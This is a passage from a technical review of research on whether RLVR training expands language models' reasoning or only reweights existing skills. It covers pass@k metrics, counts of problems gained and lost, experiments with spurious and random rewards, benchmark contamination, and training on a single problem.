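But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on LiveCodeBench as in mathematics, with the trained models ahead when few samples were drawn and the starting models ahead when many were. One of their trained models, DeepCoder-14B, also began as a distilled model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. So closely related starting models led to opposite results on the same benchmark. Lucky answers cannot explain the disagreement, and the training recipes are the likelier cause. These results show that RLVR extends coverage on code in some cases but not in others.

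### Requiring more than one success

Another way to discount luck, without using a judge, is to require the model to succeed more often than it would by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of attempts are correct. A similar earlier metric, G-Pass@k, focuses on success rates of 50% and above because its designers wanted to measure how stable a model is.

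The two kinds of curve are closely related. If G(τ) is the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

To see why, consider that a problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the integral of its derivative, k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹, from τ = 0 to p. Averaging over problems replaces the upper limit p with a factor of G(τ) inside the integral, so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 1,024 half of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.0007, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds.

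Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms. One of their test sets consisted of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The starting model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. It also clearly beat the trained models at large k on a version of the set that differed from the training problems. Its advantage held for success-rate thresholds (τ) under 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Uniform guessing among 30 answers succeeds 3.3% of the time, so the starting model did worse than random guessing on many of the problems it appeared able to solve.

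The trained models were ahead at higher success-rate thresholds. On five tasks from OMEGA, the collection that includes the probability problems, the starting model reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of problems, and the GRPO model did so on 22.7%. At an 80% success rate, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

A lead at these thresholds could come from either expansion or reweighting. Suppose a model solves a problem by sound reasoning in 5% of its attempts and training raises this to 50%. The problem then newly counts at τ = 0.2, although the model could already solve it. Cover@τ excludes rare genuine successes along with lucky ones, and the dispute is about the rare genuine ones. The most useful threshold for this dispute is just above the rate of lucky success, perhaps 5% for the 30-answer problems and 0.5% for AIME. Even at that threshold, the metric uses only final answers, so it doesn't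 distinguish sound reasoning from a shortcut that works reasonably often.

### Later replications

*AGPO* (2026) notes that pass@k is still the usual measure of what a model can reach. Several newer comparisons agree that the pass@k curves of base and trained models converge. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) had already found this for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, whose pass@k at large k stayed level or fell slightly after training.

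*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied the test to factual recall instead of mathematics, using three sets of trivia-style questions. Models trained by reinforcement learning did much better than the models they started from up to k = 64, but the gap narrowed as k approached 256. The paper explains this by saying that training mainly makes facts the model already holds easier to retrieve, rather than adding new ones. This is plausible for recall, because rewarding a model's own attempts gives it no way to work out a name it has never seen. The small range of possible answers on AIME cannot explain why the gap narrowed on these questions.

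The pattern also depends on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, as in earlier work. When the researchers applied it directly to a pretraining checkpoint, both rose. They describe this as expansion, but the evidence at k = 32 is weak, because making a success more frequent when it already occurs once in 200 attempts would also raise pass@32.

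Results on newer base models are less dependable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares base models, ordinary RLVR and a version of RLVR that adjusts the difficulty of the training problems, with up to 256 attempts. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR finished at 13.3% on AIME 2024, against 16.7% for the base model, and at 13.3% on AIME 2025, against 10.0%. Each set has 30 problems, so each difference amounts to one problem. The scores, which include 0% for a single attempt on AIME 2024, are also surprisingly low for a model that had learned from a much stronger reasoner. Wen and colleagues use the same model to judge other models' AIME solutions. A short token limit or faulty answer extraction could explain the low scores.

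## Counting problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models problem by problem on a few small sets. *The Invisible Leash* does this for 3,404 problems from 13 benchmarks and concludes that reinforcement learning usually loses more problems than it gains.

### Four classes of problem

Like effective support, the accounting uses a probability threshold ε, but it applies the threshold to whole correct answers. A correct answer is kept if its probability is above ε both before and after training, gained if only after, and lost if only before. The fourth class contains correct answers whose probability is not above ε at either point.

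The researchers count problems rather than individual answers, because any particular long answer is far too improbable to pass a practical threshold. A problem is within a model's reach if at least one of k attempts ends in the right answer, so k sets the threshold.

Their main subject is ProRL, a model that NVIDIA made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. Both models made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each non-mathematics problem. These are the counts for the first version of ProRL.

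| Benchmark | Problems | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 497 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Minerva | 272 | 173 | 0 | 22 | 77 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 600 | 3 | 26 | 46 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 433 | 75 | 3 | 26 | 329 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 100 | 94 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
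| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 67 | 5 | 13 | 43 |
| LiveBench, language | 50 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| SciBench (college science) | 692 | 616 | 10 | 35 | 31 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 323 | 129 | 10 | 21 | 163 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 73 |
| All | 3,404 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |

The researchers compute four rates from the totals. With K problems kept, G gained and L lost:

- The retention rate, K/(K + L), is the share of the base model's problems that the trained model still solves. Here it is 2,400/2,563, or 93.6%.
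- The discovery rate, G/(K + G), is the share of the trained model's problems that are new. Here it is 36/2,436, or 1.5%.
- The harmonic mean of those two rates is high only if both are. Here it is 2.9%.
- The net change, (G − L)/(K + G + L), is −127/2,599, or −4.9%.

They found more losses than gains in every model in their main comparison, including models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though the larger models gained and lost far fewer problems. On the two LiveCodeBench versions, AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 6 problems and lost 8, and Skywork-OR1-7B gained 7 and lost 11. These differences of two and four problems are too small to overturn Wen and colleagues' finding that both models were clearly ahead on most versions of that benchmark at up to 1,024 attempts.

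Easy benchmarks such as MATH500 leave almost no room for gains, so it helps to divide each count by the number of problems that could have been gained or lost. ProRL gained 36 of the 841 problems that the base model had missed (4.3%) and lost 163 of the 2,563 that it had solved (6.4%). In mathematics, it gained 5 problems (3.7%) and lost 56 (4.0%). Those counts differ mostly because the base model had solved far more mathematics problems than it had missed.

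The counts are also based only on final answers, and with 8,192 attempts, even uniform guessing would get an AIME problem right at least once 99.97% of the time. Training made ProRL's answers less varied. In 32 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, the base model's final answers were about as spread out as nine equally common answers would be, and ProRL's were about as spread out as three or four. Some of the AIME losses may therefore be problems that the base model solved only by guessing. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the 22 losses on Minerva, where answers are free-form.

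### Answers that training never samples

*The Invisible Leash* also gives a theoretical reason to expect few gains. An answer with zero probability never appears among the model's attempts, so it never receives a reward or contributes to an update, and its probability stays at zero.

This theorem does little to constrain real models, because softmax gives every answer a positive probability. Its corollary, that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit, also does little, because both limits are 100% if both models have some chance of success on every problem.

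A second theorem deals with answers that are merely rare. It assumes that training never samples a correct answer whose probability is below ε, so that the answer's probability changes only when the update pushes wrong answers down. After M updates with step size η, a correct answer of T tokens then has a probability of at most

ε · exp(2ηTM)

The researchers argue that this stays negligible as ε shrinks towards zero. But in an experiment ε is fixed, and the exponential can be large. With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of one in a million, the factor is e², about 7. With a step size ten times larger, it is e²⁰, about 500 million. The bound therefore allows an answer to start just below the threshold and finish well above it.

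Training also samples rare answers. If a training set contains 1,000 problems that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, a pass with 16 rollouts per problem will produce one or two successes. The resulting update changes parameters the model uses for every problem, so a step it learns on one problem can make a correct answer to another more likely, even if that answer has never appeared in a rollout.

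Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, worked out what happens to unsampled options in a simplified case, a single update to the choice of a single token. Let Q be the total probability of all correct tokens, N the number of rollouts, and r₊ and r₋ the rewards for a correct and an incorrect token. The change in Q is

ΔQ = (η/N) · [ (r₊ − S)(1 − Q)A + (S − r₋)QB + S(QU₋ − (1 − Q)U₊) ]

A and B are the sums of squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled incorrect tokens, and U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled ones. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' probabilities, each multiplied by the token's reward. The first two terms are never negative, so rewarding sampled correct tokens and penalising sampled incorrect ones both help. The last term can be positive or negative. If incorrect tokens dominate the sample, S is negative and the update raises the scores of all unsampled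 tokens, including correct ones that have never been rewarded. If correct tokens dominate, the update lowers those scores, which is one way a model can lose a correct but uncommon solution.

More rollouts shrink the last term. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of never appearing in 16 draws, but only a 0.6% chance of never appearing in 512. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 still has a 99.5% chance of never appearing in 512 draws, so the sampling problem remains for very rare tokens.

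If sampling is what limits RLVR, training on solutions from outside the model should gain more problems. *The Invisible Leash* tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. Over six mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, SFT gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. The difference fits the argument, although DAPO's 48 gains still need an explanation.

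### Longer training on more varied tasks

ProRL's developers drew the opposite conclusion about their own model. In the title of their first paper, from May 2025, they claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed at every number of attempts they tried. In their view, base models catch up mainly in specialised domains that the models' earlier training had already covered well.

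*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, with 16 or 32 rollouts per problem at a high temperature of 1.2. A small KL penalty held the model near a reference copy. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, the developers replaced that copy with a recent version of the model, which cancelled the penalty for the drift so far. The penalty's weight, β = 0.0001, was also so small that the ideal reweighting formula would permit a factor of exp(10,000).

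Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of about 100 puzzle generators with automatic checkers. Part of the gain on puzzles has little to do with reasoning. The instructions asked for the answer between special tags, but the base model consistently put it in a LaTeX box, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A model that always uses the wrong format will fail at every k, however well it reasons, so scoring zero at every k is not enough to show that the model lacked a skill.

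The researchers behind *The Invisible Leash* therefore retested both models with a more forgiving procedure. They accepted boxed answers, converted fractions and other notation, and allowed up to 16,384 attempts. The outcome depended on the puzzle:

- On graph colouring, palindromes and advanced geometry, both models solved nearly everything given enough attempts.
- On dice probabilities, one-dimensional grid patterns, a planning task called Boxnet and colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL reached problems that the base model did not.
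- On counting legs, family relationships and power functions, the base model reached more.

They explain the gains in two ways. Some puzzles consist of small parts that the base model could already handle but rarely combined correctly, and in others ProRL had mainly learned the required format. They also take the base model's pass@k on these tasks, which was low at small k but rose steadily, as evidence that training only amplified existing abilities. The format explanation points to elicitation. But combining familiar parts into whole answers that the base model almost never produces does meet the definition of expansion when it is applied to whole answers.

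The total of 36 problems gained and 163 lost excludes all of these puzzles, which ProRL's developers had singled out as hard for the base model.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) then extended the training in ProRL v2 to find out whether a model keeps improving or levels off. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k after more than 3,000 steps. On the 13 benchmarks, the second version gained 48 problems and lost 175. Both counts are 12 higher than the first version's, so the net loss is still 127.

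By then, further training of the same kind had almost stopped helping. Liu and colleagues continued training the second version in two ways. Another 535 steps with 16 rollouts per problem raised the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.02, while 191 steps with 512 rollouts per problem, which took 30% more time, raised it to 63.03. So part of the plateau came from the training procedure. The scores don't measure whether the model solved new problems or solved familiar ones more reliably.

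### How an unchanged model gains problems

Gains and losses also appear when training has no effect, because a finite number of attempts can all fail on a problem the model is able to solve.

Suppose a model fails k times in a row. The largest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which k failures have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k

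The bound is 4.6% for 64 attempts, so a problem that the base model "cannot solve" in 64 attempts may be one it solves almost once in every 20. The bound falls to 1.2% for 256 attempts, 0.29% for 1,024, and 0.037% for 8,192.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and we run it twice with 64 attempts each time. The chance that every attempt in a run fails is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47%. The problem counts as gained if it is unsolved in the first run and solved in the second, which has a probability of about 25%. It is just as likely to count as lost. Among 100 such problems, rerunning an unchanged model would produce about 25 gains and 25 losses.

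The size of this effect on a whole benchmark follows from the base model's own pass@k curve. For one problem, the chance of a false gain is

(1 − p)ᵏ · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = (1 − p)ᵏ − (1 − p)²ᵏ

which is pass@2k minus pass@k. Two runs of k attempts amount to one run of 2k, and the false gains are the problems that the second half adds. An unchanged model is therefore expected to gain as many problems as it would solve by doubling its attempts. A larger k reduces the noise only where the curve has flattened.

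In published figures, ProRL's base model solved 1,345 of 1,547 mathematics problems with 256 attempts and 1,411 with 8,192. That is an increase of 66 over five doublings, or about 13 per doubling. If the two evaluations used comparable settings, rerunning the base model in this range would gain roughly 13 problems and lose roughly 13, with more at 256 attempts and probably fewer at 8,192. Chance alone could therefore explain ProRL's 5 gains in mathematics, but its 56 losses are far more than would be expected by chance.

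A separate DAPO run from the same base model shows a similar pattern. *The Invisible Leash* lists the counts every 30 steps, with 256 attempts per problem. After 30 steps the model had gained 25 mathematics problems and lost 38. After 300 steps it had gained 12 and lost 90. If the early gains were new skills, one would expect them to accumulate, but their number fell by about half. A gain that appears at several checkpoints may still be due to chance. Each checkpoint is compared with the same base-model results, so a problem that the base model missed through bad luck can look like a gain every time.

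### Controls for luck

The simplest control is to run the base model a second time, with the same settings and number of attempts, and count the problems that only the second run solves. This count is the noise floor, and only gains well above it need an explanation other than chance. An evaluator who already has 2k attempts per problem can estimate the floor from the difference between pass@2k and pass@k.

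Passing this test rules out luck but not reweighting. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 30%, the base model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, while the trained model will almost always solve it at least once. About half of such problems will count as gained, twice as many as in a rerun of the base model, even though the base model could solve them all.

More attempts can separate these cases, and they are needed only for problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. Giving all 1,547 problems 1,024 attempts instead of 64 would take about 1.5 million extra attempts per model, while giving 1,024 new attempts to 50 problems on which the models differed would take 51,200. As a small example, *What Does an LLM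 Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

The retest should use fresh attempts, because the evaluator selected these problems for their unusual first results. It should also run the base model on the gained problems and the trained model on the lost ones, because retesting only the gained problems can remove gains but not losses.

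McNemar's test, a paired test, can show whether an imbalance between gains and losses is larger than chance would produce. If training changed nothing, each problem gained or lost was equally likely to be either. ProRL's 199 gained or lost problems are then like 199 coin tosses, and the test calculates how often those would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 163. Applied to the counts in *The Invisible Leash*, it gives these results.

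| Trained model | Attempts (mathematics / other) | Gained | Lost | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 36 | 163 | under 1 in a billion |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 48 | 175 | under 1 in a billion |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 26 | 86 | under 1 in a million |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 28 | 56 | 0.3% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 8 | 23 | 1% |
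| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 16 | 23 | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 / none | 83 | 104 | 14% |

The net losses of ProRL and Skywork-OR1 are real, at least in the sense that these models find right answers to fewer problems at these budgets. Chance is enough to explain the results for Phi-4 and OLMo. OLMo exchanged 187 problems, nearly as many as the first ProRL, but a small model with only 256 attempts has many problems that it might solve in one run and miss in the next. The test can't replace the rerun because it measures only the balance between gains and losses, so thirty real gains and thirty real losses would look like no change.

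Pairing also makes small differences in success rates easier to detect, because success rates vary far more between problems than between two closely related models on one problem. Liu and colleagues compared their two continuations of ProRL on more than 10,000 problems and found an average difference in pass@1 of 0.33 percentage points. In a paired t-test, this was 4.84 times its standard error. If success rates have a standard deviation of 40 points across problems, the same difference would be only about 0.6 standard errors in an unpaired comparison of the same size. Even the paired result applies only to the two models that Liu and colleagues trained. A training run with a different random seed might gain and lose different problems, and evaluators can measure that variation only by repeating the training.

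## Training signals too poor to teach the skill

Besides looking for a skill in repeated samples from the base model, researchers can train the model on a signal that contains too little information to teach the skill. A reward decided by a coin toss, for example, contains no information about algebra. If a model trained with that reward gets better at algebra, it must already have had the skill, and training only made it use the skill more often.

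This inference applies only to the part of the gain that the poor signal reproduces. Suppose proper training adds 30 points to a score and training on coin tosses adds 20. The other 10 points may come from expansion or reweighting, and the coin-toss result is no evidence for either. Proper training may even have produced its first 20 points in a different way. What the model already had also matters, because a memorised answer or a formatting habit can raise a score as much as a skill can.

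### Random, empty and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. They tried five rules:

- True answer: the response gives the correct answer.
- Majority vote: the response gives the answer that was most common among 64 attempts by the base model.
- Wrong label: the response gives a particular wrong answer. For this rule, the researchers trained only on problems where the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.
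- Random: a simulated coin comes up heads, whatever the response.
- Format: the response puts something in a LaTeX box, whether or not it is right.

The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| True answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from the true reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still favoured mostly correct working, because many of those labels were close to the right answer. That can't explain the gain from random rewards. Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% affected how fast the model improved, but the model still gained 15 to 20 points. With no rewards at all, the model didn't change, because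 GRPO learns only from differences between rewards.

The researchers then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models nearly always stayed level or got worse when the reward was random, incorrect or based only on format. Random rewards can't teach any model mathematics, so the difference probably comes from what each family learned during pretraining.

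### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers although it could not run the code. It also made up the code's output, often accurately. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (The paper also gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

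To see how much this habit contributed, the researchers sorted the 500 problems by whether the model used Python before training and again after 150 steps. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method before → after | Random reward: problems | Correct before → after | True reward: problems | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → Python | 268 | 164 → 155 | 165 | 105 → 119 |
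| Python → words | 57 | 34 → 41 | 160 | 93 → 125 |
| Words → Python | 142 | 34 → 98 | 72 | 20 → 56 |
| Words → words | 33 | 15 → 31 | 103 | 29 → 91 |
| All | 500 | 247 → 325 | 500 | 247 → 391 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 additional correct answers came from problems on which the model switched to Python. With true rewards, only 36 of 144 did. The largest share, 62, came from problems that the model answered in words both before and after training, where its accuracy rose from 28% to 88%. True rewards also increased the use of Python at first, but later reduced it. The two rewards therefore improved the same model in largely different ways. The improvement in verbal reasoning may still be reweighting, but the experiment with random rewards can't establish that.

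Further experiments showed that the habit affects accuracy. Rewarding the model just for including the word "python" brought code into more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps and raised its score. Even without training, making it open with a promise to use Python added 15.0 points. The format reward stopped helping when it also required an answer without Python. But the wrong-label reward kept its full MATH-500 gain under the same restriction, so Python is only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues mention that training may also have encouraged the model to repeat itself less.

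Writing code does not always help. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and those answers were correct less often (39.9%) than its answers without code (61.5%). Nearly all of that model's gain came from problems on which it stopped writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains that did not involve code. Spurious rewards helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, and the model almost never wrote code on either, before or after training.

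### How noise can push in one direction

Under GRPO, random rewards should cancel out, since they are as likely to encourage a token as to discourage it. In practice an imbalance remains, which Shao and colleagues trace to clipping, a rule that limits how much any one batch of rollouts can change the model.

Clipping depends on r, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the usual setting, clipping begins when r leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, it blocks updates that would raise the token's probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below 0.8, it blocks updates that would lower the probability further but keeps those that would raise it. With random rewards, the updates balance out on average inside the range, and outside it the remaining updates move the probability back toward the range.

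Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never happens, while the upward one still does. This applies to any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. Noise combined with clipping thus tends to strengthen choices the model already makes confidently.

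When Shao and colleagues used three different methods to remove clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance within 650 steps. Performance in individual runs could still rise or fall considerably by chance, so one successful run with random rewards is weak evidence of a systematic effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in the reasoning model QwQ and in Llama models, contrary to what Shao and colleagues found for Llama. And they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards didn't consistently improve results and sometimes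 made them worse. So it remains unclear when and why random rewards work.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues propose that random rewards helped Qwen2.5 because the test problems were already in its training data. They prompted models with the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly. On AIME, it completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

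Shao and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared too late to be in the pretraining data, the true reward had a clear advantage over the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues built a test that no model could have memorised by randomly generating arithmetic expressions from integers up to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained on 700 expressions and tested on 300, with separate runs for five-step and ten-step calculations. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

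This experiment shows that random rewards don't improve every kind of mathematics, but it doesn't prove that leaked problems caused the gains on MATH-500. Long calculations may simply offer no better habit to switch to. The researchers also changed the true reward. Exact answers with many decimal places were so rare that they gave partial credit instead. For an output a and a correct answer b, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward was

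r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

An answer of 102 instead of 100 would therefore earn 0.49. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned more on average than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Wu and colleagues take this as progress beyond the base model's limit, but 16 attempts are far too few to establish that limit. Reweighting could produce the same result if the base model calculated accurately once in 100 attempts.

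Even if contamination explains the random-reward gains, they aren't new capability, because training would have brought out answers the model had already memorised rather than a method for solving problems. Part of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards may also be recall, so we can learn little about reasoning by comparing it with the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

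*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes much of what needs proving, because the model may also get a question right after training by switching to a better method.

The starting score of 49.4% is a separate problem, because the base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, lowers that score considerably. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random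 rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt and requires no training.

### Training on a single problem

A correct reward can also be a poor signal if it always comes from the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and generated 8 rollouts per copy. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

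| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of their training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The solution reduces to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699. The base model already usually carried out the earlier steps, and 57.8% of its 128 attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70. The answer key had the less accurate 12.8, which the model gave in 6.3% of attempts. This problem could hardly teach the number theory and geometry in MATH500, yet training on single problems improved scores in every subject area of the benchmark.

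The researchers had chosen their best examples using a training run on all 1,209 problems, but the choice wasn't crucial. Training on almost any problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more, except when the problem was so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. When the model trained on the sail problem, its training accuracy was close to 100% before step 100, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on the training problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

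The training objective usually includes a term that encourages variety in the model's output. Training with that term alone, and no reward for correct answers, added 27.4 points on MATH500, 73% of the 37.6 points gained with one problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues also attribute much of the gain from some single problems, and from the full set, to fixing the format of answers. A model that already solves a problem but presents the result badly needs very little information to improve its score.

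Format may also affect the results outside mathematics. Training on one mathematics problem raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from 30.2% to as much as 33.4%. Multiple-choice scores depend on how the grader finds the chosen letter. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which studies how much of such out-of-domain gains comes from format, gives an example from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the usual extraction finds no such letter, the code searches the text for one.

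As with random rewards, the results depend on the model family. Wang, Yang and colleagues report gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as well as for Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the method on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models but on few of the others.

### Counting parameters and bits

Counting training problems is a crude way to measure how much a signal can teach. The single problem above came with 1,024 graded rollouts per step, and each grade can carry up to one bit of information. A more direct approach is to limit how much training can change the model. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, selected a small random set of the model's parameters, trained only those, and froze the rest. They then measured the share of the full fine-tuning gain that this recovered:

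recovered share = (score with n trained parameters − base score) / (score with full fine-tuning − base score)

Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two short sentences of plain text. That is enough to select a format or a familiar method, but far too little to store a new body of knowledge. The model must therefore already have contained most of what produced the first half of the gain. The result is less informative about the other half, because tens of thousands of parameters can hold much more. A gain that needs many randomly chosen parameters isn't necessarily a new capability, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

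*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), also by Donoway and colleagues, measures information in the training examples instead. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a good prediction is cheap. Now let the model predict each training label before learning from it. With n examples, and pᵢ₋₁ standing for the model after i − 1 of them, the excess description length is

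EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ given xᵢ) − n · L

L is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode each label on new examples. The difference is the number of extra bits needed because the model had not yet learned the task.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples of a yes-or-no task, and its loss falls from 1 bit per label to 0.1. If the loss stays at 1 bit for the first 20 examples and then drops to 0.1, the excess is 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the excess is about 450 bits. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but in the first it needed much less information from the data, as one would expect if it already had the ability. Random yes-or-no labels give an excess near zero, because the model learns nothing that helps it predict new labels and its loss stays at about 1 bit per label throughout.

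A low value can still mislead when examples are unusually informative. If 1,024 equally plausible rules each predict a different label for some example, that label carries only 10 bits but identifies the rule. The paper uses toy models to explore such cases. It also shows that learning a format produces a brief early saving, distinct from the one that comes with a new ability. The measure requires labels to predict, so it applies naturally to supervised fine-tuning but not directly to RLVR, where the model writes its own answers.

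### Separating format from reasoning inside the model

Several of these experiments don't establish how much of the gain comes from formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* addresses this by grading every answer in two ways and examining what changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns a dictionary of patterns in such lists. This dictionary has 12,288 patterns, called features, and the SAE rewrites each list as a sum of at most 32 of them. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. The researchers trained one dictionary on data from the base model and all later checkpoints together and then kept it fixed, because with separate dictionaries, feature 500 could mean something different at each checkpoint.

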